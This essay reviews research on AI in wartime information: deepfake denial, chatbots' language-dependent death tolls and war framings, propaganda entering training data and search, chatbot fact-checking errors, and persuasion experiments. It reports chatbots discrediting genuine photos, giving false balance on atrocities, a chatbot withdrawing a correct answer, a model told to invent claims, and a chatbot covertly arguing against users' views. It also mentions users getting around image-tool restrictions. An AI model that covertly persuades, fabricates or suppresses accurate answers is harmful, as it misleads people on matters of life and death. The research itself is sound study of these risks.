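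A politician's offensive remark also differs from a bombed school in other ways. People watching a war usually know neither the victims nor the place, which should make a denial easier to accept, but they may also have strong views about who is to blame. The experiments did not test photographs, which are often the first evidence of an attack. They found that calling a story fake worked at least as well as simply denying it, but did not show that it worked much better, so a government that has always denied killing civilians may gain little by calling the evidence a deepfake.

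Defendants could also use this tactic in court. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) considers trials at the International Criminal Court, where a commander could claim that the voice giving an unlawful order in a recording was cloned. It argues that such a claim can help the defence procedurally without convincing the judges. Prosecutors may have to spend time and money proving that the recording is genuine, even if the defence has no evidence that anyone altered it.

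### Has AI added much?

Alimardani and Rigot think AI lets every side both invent evidence and dismiss real documentation, which makes even true warnings less convincing. During the June 2025 war, some Iranians assumed that their government was exaggerating the death toll until they saw the destruction themselves. Iranians also received AI-generated emergency alerts alongside real ones while Israel was ordering people to leave parts of Tehran. People could have died from ignoring a real alert or fled towards danger because they believed a false one.

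But Alimardani and Rigot trace much of this distrust to decades of lying by the Iranian state and to suspicion of Israel. Iranians would have had reason to doubt official death tolls even without AI, so it is hard to know how much AI added to their confusion, and nobody has tried to measure it.

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in 2023 that AI would change few minds by making false content more plentiful or more realistic. Such content was already plentiful and easy to produce, they said, and its influence is limited by how many people want it. Most people see little misinformation, and those who see a lot tend to seek it out because it suits what they already think. Older evidence on war fits this argument. Radio RTLM in Rwanda had most of its effect through people who were ready to kill, and an old photograph with a false caption can persuade a hostile audience as well as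 a new deepfake can.

An experiment by Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger also supports the sceptics. They showed Americans a deepfake of a politician in an invented scandal, and roughly four in ten believed it. About the same share believed the story when it was presented as text or audio.

In research described by PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations*, however, viewers thought less of politicians after seeing deepfakes of them, even when they realised the videos were fake. Fact-checks further reduced belief in the videos but did not repair the politicians' reputations. The damage had largely faded within a week, which suggests that a single fake has little lasting influence on opinion. But wartime decisions can be made in less than a week. Jordan, for example, cancelled its summit with President Biden within hours of the explosion at Al-Ahli hospital.

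Since 2023 fakes have become better and far more common, so the sceptics' argument needs new tests. It may still hold for public opinion. People who follow a war mostly through sources they trust will see some fakes among hundreds of real images, and the real images of Gaza or Ukraine are terrible enough to move them. AI matters more for people who have no established sources and little time, such as soldiers cut off from their units or families deciding whether to leave a city.

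It could also matter to a government deciding whether an enemy is about to attack. Trump could ask his own navy about the *Abraham Lincoln*, but no general can find out as quickly whether another country's missile launchers have moved. Bern expects Russian sources to turn to AI-generated satellite images, and some users have already got around the restrictions on Google's tools to produce fake pictures of military sites. Powerful states can check such pictures against images from their own satellites, but a smaller state may depend on images it buys or finds online. Even a warning without pictures led Egypt to send an army into Sinai in May 1967.

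## What do chatbots tell people about a war, and does it change their views?

Chatbots often give different accounts of the same war in different languages, and some chatbots do this much more than others. In experiments, people who talked to a chatbot that was trying to persuade them moved about nine points on a 100-point scale towards its position. When a chatbot argued covertly during eight weeks of everyday use, opinions hardly changed. These experiments measured views on political issues in general, not support for a war.

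A chatbot runs on a large language model (LLM), an AI system that learns to produce text by training on very large amounts of text. People scrolling through social media come across fake videos by chance, but they ask a chatbot their own questions and usually get one confident answer. In a 2026 survey by the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, 10% of respondents had used a chatbot for news in the previous week.

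### Death tolls in four languages

Steinert and Kazenwadel tested GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT in 2023. They randomly chose 50 Israeli airstrikes on Palestinians and 50 Turkish airstrikes on Kurds from the Uppsala programme's records. They gave the model each strike's date and place and asked how many people had died. They asked about the Israeli strikes in Hebrew and Arabic, and about the Turkish strikes in Turkish and Kurdish. Because the model's answers vary, they asked every question 50 times in each language, which produced about 10,000 answers.

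On average, the estimates were 34% lower in Hebrew than in Arabic and 33% lower in Turkish than in Kurdish, give or take 11 or 12 percentage points. The first version of Steinert and Kazenwadel's study, which used only ten strikes per conflict and ten repetitions, found a gap of 27%.

The 34% does not mean quite what it seems to. For each strike, the researchers divided the difference between the two figures by their average:

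gap = (A − H) ÷ ((A + H) ÷ 2)

Here A is the average death toll in the Arabic answers and H the average in the Hebrew ones. If the Arabic answers average 20 deaths and the Hebrew ones 14.2, the gap is the difference of 5.8 divided by 17.1, the average of the two figures, or 34%. The Hebrew figure is 29% lower than the Arabic one, and the Arabic figure is 41% higher than the Hebrew one. The University of Zurich told the press that the Arabic estimates were "34% higher", which is a different measure. Steinert and Kazenwadel divided by the average because a few extreme answers then distort the result less.

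The researchers left out answers that denied the strike had happened or described a different event. These were much more common in the attacker's language, with 50 in Hebrew and 52 in Turkish, compared with seven in Arabic and none in Kurdish. Counting them as zero deaths raised the average gap to more than 50%.

When the researchers asked more generally what had happened in a strike, the Arabic answers mentioned civilian casualties more than twice as often as the Hebrew ones, and mentioned children being killed six times as often. The Hebrew answers used the word "terrorist" more than six times as often as the Arabic ones. The Kurdish answers mentioned children being killed ten times as often as the Turkish ones.

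### Why the answers differed

Steinert and Kazenwadel found two causes. One is that the press in the attacker's language may hardly report the deaths. They searched a large news archive for Turkish reports on the 50 Turkish strikes and found a death toll for only one strike. The reported toll was one death, while the Uppsala programme had recorded five. A model trained on few reports of a strike may deny it or describe another event instead. The Turkish answers often described 13 dead Turks in a cave. They were captives killed in 2021, and Turkey blamed their deaths on the PKK, the Kurdish armed group it was bombing.

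The other cause is that the model matched strikes to the wrong death tolls. It learns which words often appear together, so when someone asks about a little-known strike on Gaza, it may give the toll of a more famous one or the total for a whole war. Famous strikes are usually deadlier, which pushes the answers up. They are also likely to be more prominent in Arabic, the language of the people who were bombed, which would push the Arabic answers up further.

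A comparison with Arabic news reports supports this explanation. The tolls in those reports agreed with the Uppsala figures, but the model's Arabic answers were significantly higher than both. Its Hebrew answers were also above the reported tolls, but on average they were closer to the record, which itself probably misses some deaths. The study shows that the answers differed by language, but not that answers in the attacker's language were less accurate.

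The evidence on causes is incomplete because the archive held no Hebrew or Kurdish newspapers. The researchers also chose two conflicts in which the opposing sides speak different languages, which made a language gap especially likely. They left out wars involving English-speaking countries because the model performed much better in English.

Steinert and Kazenwadel repeated the test on GPT-4 with ten strikes from each conflict and found the same pattern. GPT-4 denied fewer strikes and gave fewer exact numbers, perhaps because OpenAI had trained it to indicate when it lacked information. Steinert and Kazenwadel call this result tentative.

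### Do newer models have the same gaps?

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the death-toll test on the models of 2025 and 2026. Other tests suggest that language still affects what these models say about a war, but those tests mostly measure opinions and explanations, not numbers.

For the broadest of these studies, *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) asked GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash about the war in Ukraine in 112 languages. Each model rated its agreement with ten pro-Russian and ten pro-Ukrainian statements, ten times per language. In one pair, the pro-Russian statement attributed the invasion to Russia's security concerns, and the pro-Ukrainian statement attributed it to Russia's ambition to dominate Ukraine. Chupilkin subtracted the average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian statements from the average agreement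 with the pro-Russian ones, for a score on a scale from −100 (fully pro-Ukrainian) to 100 (fully pro-Russian).

| Language | Balance |
|---|---|
| Ukrainian | −70.5 |
| Swedish | −53.9 |
| Russian | −45.0 |
| Mandarin Chinese | −42.7 |
| Sango (Central African Republic) | −27.3 |

The answers leaned towards Ukraine in every language, but much less in some than in others. In countries whose official languages produced relatively pro-Russian answers, the public tended to have a better opinion of Russia (a correlation of 0.57 across 35 countries), and governments tended to give Ukraine less aid relative to the size of their economies (a correlation of −0.71 across 41 donors).

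Chupilkin suggests that wartime propaganda gets into the data models are trained on. Part of this is well established. Hannah Waight and colleagues found in 2026 that Chinese state-coordinated media appear in training data, and that training a model on more of this material changes its answers. There is also a lot of such material. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), a collection of 118 million state media articles, contains 215,984 English-language articles from Russian state media, substantially more than from Ukrainian state media.

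But Chupilkin did not trace any answer to its source, and there are other possible explanations. Little text exists online in Sango, for instance, so a model may understand the statements less well and give ratings closer to the middle. A computer also translated the statements and checked the translations. Many of the statements are judgements about blame and justice, so a difference between languages does not always mean that one answer is factually wrong.

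Samokhodskyi (2026), in *The AI lens of cognitive warfare*, describes a smaller test that dealt more directly with facts. Six chatbots answered seven questions based on Russian disinformation, each in English, Ukrainian and Russian. One question was whether Ukraine had staged the massacre in Bucha, a town near Kyiv where Russian troops killed hundreds of civilians in 2022. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok answered 86% to 95% of the questions correctly and never endorsed the propaganda outright. In Russian, the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek endorsed Kremlin claims in two of its seven answers (29%), and Alice, made by the Russian company Yandex, did so in six (86%).

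The chatbot Alice refused to answer most of the questions in English. *Russia's war in Ukraine* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that it first answered a question about Bucha correctly in English, then replaced the answer with a statement that it could not respond. A chatbot may therefore contain accurate information that its owner prevents users from seeing.

But national chatbots do not always favour their own side. In July 2026, Russia Matters, a Harvard project, reported on chatbots' answers about who was winning the war in Ukraine. Alice called it a stalemate, and the Ukrainian chatbot Lapathoniia said that Russia had the advantage.

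On subjects other than war, models also differ widely in how much their answers change with the language. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) asked models to vote on Swiss ballot questions in the country's four national languages. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four on 97.9% of the votes, but Mistral, a French model, did so on only 50%. *Same question, different history* (2026) found that a model's answer about who invented a technology could depend on the language, again with large differences between models. It concludes that developers can reduce the problem.

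The language used can affect a model's choices in a simulated nuclear crisis. In one scenario in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), where the two sides were evenly matched, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched nuclear weapons in 93% of runs in English and 17% in Japanese. GPT-5.2 launched them in at least 93% of runs in every scenario and language. These simulations do not show how a government would use such advice.

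### Does searching the web help?

Most chatbots can now search the web, which should help with the little-known strikes that GPT-3.5 got wrong. But searching can also bring propaganda into their answers. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a British think tank, asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek more than 300 questions about the war in Ukraine in five western European languages, and about one answer in five cited Russian state or state-linked sources (Euronews, 2025).

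Chatbots cited such sources more often when the question was slanted. According to dev.ua, the sources appeared in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% of answers to biased ones and 24% of answers to questions meant to draw out propaganda, such as a request for sources on Ukrainian refugees "plotting terrorist attacks". People who already believe a false claim may therefore be more likely to receive sources that support it. But a chatbot can also cite a Russian website to contradict it, so these percentages do not measure how often the answers were false.

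Results also depend on how a study defines propaganda. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026), a hawkish American policy group, found "state-aligned propaganda" in 57% of chatbot answers. Its count included Al Jazeera, which Qatar funds, along with Pravda and China Daily, and the group had told the chatbots to cite their sources.

A chatbot may also search more in one language than in another. The Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, tested four chatbots in March 2026, during the first weeks of the war with Iran. For its report *Lost in Translation*, it asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok the same questions in English and Persian. ChatGPT's English answers contained nearly 300 links and its Persian answers none. Gemini referred to the war and to American casualties in English, but in Persian it discussed what American involvement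 would probably look like if a war broke out.

The missing links suggest that ChatGPT searched the web when answering in English but relied on its training data when answering in Persian. If so, web search widened the gap between languages, and Persian speakers got the outdated answers. The league could not say why the Persian answers missed the war. Its questions deliberately included antisemitic claims and slurs, so the results may not apply to ordinary questions about the fighting.

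When a search finds conflicting reports, the model has to choose between them. *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) found that models can favour information in some languages over others, so a propagandist could make a false claim more likely to appear in an answer by writing it in a favoured language. The experiments gave the models little time to reason, and the strongest current models may do better.

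Chatbots also tend to rely on government sources. In *The Bias in the Machine*, Ram compared three chatbots' answers about the war between Israel and Hamas in Hebrew, Arabic and English. The answers differed in their facts, in whom they held responsible and in the sources they used. They also relied heavily on official state institutions, even when those institutions were spreading contested or misleading claims. A chatbot may therefore repeat a state's denial of an airstrike in an answer that looks neutral.

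Users can produce a similar result by asking for balance. In *The AI lens of cognitive warfare*, Samokhodskyi counts it as false balance when a chatbot says that who provoked the war in Ukraine "depends on one's perspective". *Can AI Make Conflicts Worse?* (2026) tested what happens when people press for such answers about documented atrocities. Most models failed 13% to 20% of the time at first, but the rate rose to between 87% and 100% for the five most affected when users added phrases such as "give me both sides". In one test, Grok 4 was asked to present the 1995 genocide at Srebrenica, in Bosnia, as an open question.

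### Checking war footage

On X, people can reply to any post and ask Grok whether it is true, and many did so during the wars of 2025. DFRLab examined about 130,000 posts from the war between Israel and Iran that June. It found that Grok gave conflicting answers about one AI-generated video of a wrecked airport, sometimes within a minute. Some replies said the damage was real and others said it was not, and Grok placed the airport in Beirut, Gaza and Tehran in different replies.

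During the fighting between India and Pakistan a month earlier, the news agency AFP reported that Grok had identified old footage of Khartoum airport, in Sudan, as a missile strike on a Pakistani air base. In August 2025 Grok told users that an AFP photograph of Mariam Dawwas, an emaciated girl in Gaza City, showed a child in Yemen in 2018. The photographer had taken it that month. People then accused a French member of parliament who had shared the photograph of spreading disinformation. In 2026 some chatbots made a similar mistake about the graves of the schoolchildren in Minab.

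In the cases from Gaza and Minab, the chatbots discredited genuine evidence. But journalists and researchers collected these examples because the answers were wrong. Without a count of the correct answers, nobody can calculate an error rate or tell whether the chatbots of late 2026 do better.

A controlled experiment suggests one reason for such mistakes. *Naming places makes AI models fabricate disaster damage* (Chen, Dai and colleagues, 2026) asked 27 models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, whether satellite and aerial images showed damaged buildings. The images showed areas hit by 43 disasters, and each damaged area also had an image from before the disaster, when every building was intact. Some prompts included a sentence that named a place but did not mention any disaster. The table shows how often the models reported damage.

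| Place named in the question | Intact buildings | Damaged buildings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% | 68.5% |
| The place in the image, where a disaster occurred | 12.6% | 72.7% |
| Another place, with no well-known disaster | 2.5% | 54.5% |

One model correctly reported no damage in an image of the port of Beirut from before the 2020 explosion, but reported damage when the question named the port. Adding the date of the disaster to the place name raised the rate of false damage reports across all models to 21.6%. When the question gave both the place and the date, the models even reported damage in 9.2% of their answers about a plain grey image.

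GPT-3.5 made much the same mistake when it gave the toll of a famous airstrike for an obscure one. In both cases, a well-known event replaced the one in the question. Chen and colleagues found that the effect was larger for disasters the models knew more about. In open-weight models, it disappeared when the model did not recognise the disaster. The effect was also larger in languages with big Wikipedia editions, so models can sometimes produce fewer false reports in a language with less text.

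War affected the models' answers even when the question named no place. The researchers showed the models images of undamaged residential areas in 34 countries and asked where each one was. When the models with public weights wrongly placed an image from a peaceful country in a country at war, they reported damage in 19.3% of their answers, compared with 6.9% when they wrongly placed it in another peaceful country. When they wrongly chose a country at war, they chose Ukraine 58% of the time.

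The experiment used overhead images of disasters, not videos of fighting. If the same bias affects war footage, a chatbot will be too likely to confirm a false report of destruction in a city like Kharkiv and to miss a real attack on a little-known village. Telling the models to rely only on the image removed most of the effect but made them miss much more real damage.

### Can a chatbot change people's minds?

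The largest experiments on AI persuasion show that a chatbot can change political opinions within minutes. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 models between December 2024 and May 2025. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. In the treatment groups, the model tried to persuade participants of an assigned position, while a control group had no persuasive conversation. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

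The average effect was 9.4 points. A version of GPT-4o released in March 2025 moved people by 11.8 points, more than the larger models GPT-4.5 and Grok-3 did. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. Participants in the first study retained between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect a month later, so a shift of nine points would have shrunk to three or four.

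Models persuaded people mainly by giving them many factual claims. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence raised its persuasive effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points, while tailoring arguments to the person added less than half a point. Each additional claim was associated with an increase of about 0.3 points in persuasion.

About 81% of the claims were mostly accurate, but the more persuasive models and instructions tended to produce more errors. When Hackenburg and colleagues combined the most persuasive settings, the estimated effect was 15.9 points and about 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. They also told one model to invent information. It made more false claims but was no more persuasive, which suggests that the errors are a by-product of making so many claims. The study therefore does not support Samokhodskyi's statement that chatbots change opinions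 "particularly when using inaccurate information". A government that wanted to build support for a war with a chatbot might do as well with a one-sided selection of true facts as with lies.

The 707 issues in the experiments included foreign policy and national defence, but the main results combine all of them, so they do not show whether opinions about a war change as easily as opinions about housing or taxes. People may hold firmer views on a war their own country is fighting than on a distant war they know little about.

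An older experiment did use claims about war, but with articles instead of conversations. Josh Goldstein, Michael Tomz and colleagues gave 8,221 Americans propaganda from real covert campaigns, or articles that GPT-3 had written to make the same points. One claimed that the United States had invented reports of a Syrian chemical attack to justify bombing a Syrian air base. Another claimed that most American drone strikes in the Middle East had targeted civilians. Of the people who read no article, 24% agreed with the claims, compared with 47% of those who read the original propaganda and 44% of those who read GPT-3's version. GPT-3, a weak model by today's standards, could persuade people of false claims about a war almost as well as human propagandists, though the researchers did not ask whether the readers' views on any war changed.

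Chatbots can also correct false beliefs. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand found in 2024 that a conversation with GPT-4 Turbo reduced belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Conspiracy theories about an enemy can raise support for a war, so such conversations might lower that support, but the researchers did not test this. Later research found that models can also persuade people to believe conspiracy theories.

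More recent experiments suggest that the models have become more persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compares them with skilled human persuaders, and *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) extends the research from opinions to behaviour. In all these studies, however, researchers recruited people to discuss a subject with a chatbot. Outside an experiment, many people would never start such a conversation or would soon leave it.

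*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) tested a more realistic situation, in which participants used a chatbot for their own purposes for eight weeks. For a randomly chosen group, the chatbot secretly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular state payment to everyone, whenever it could do so without arousing suspicion. Their opinions moved by 0.034 standard deviations. Some of the participants with an unaltered chatbot then had a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly, and their opinions moved by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much.

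The researchers chose basic income because they expected people to be easy to persuade about it. Covert persuasion about a war might achieve even less, since many people already have strong views. But people at war ask about it constantly, so a chatbot would have many more chances to persuade them than it had with basic income.

### Could different answers make a conflict worse?

Steinert and Kazenwadel suggest that differences between a chatbot's answers in different languages could help sustain conflicts. Citizens of a state that carries out airstrikes might underestimate the deaths, while the people it attacks might come to see the strikes as especially brutal. Each side would then blame the other more. But the researchers measured only the model's answers, not their effect on people's opinions. Chupilkin also leaves open whether the answers about Ukraine change anyone's beliefs.

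Johns and Davies's experiments on civilian deaths suggest that a gap of about a third in the death toll would probably have little effect on support for a war. An answer that denies a strike happened could matter more, because the reader would have no deaths to weigh. If Silverman is right, such a denial would mislead mainly people who follow the war from a distance.

Whether a chatbot widens or narrows the gap between two publics also depends on what people would otherwise read. In Chupilkin's test, the Russian-language answers were less favourable to Ukraine than the Ukrainian ones but still clearly leaned towards Ukraine. Such answers would give a Russian who relies on state television an account closer to the one Ukrainians get. But many Russians cannot easily use Western chatbots, because sanctions and the companies' own restrictions limit access. Alice, which repeated the Kremlin's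 version in six of its seven Russian answers, remains available.
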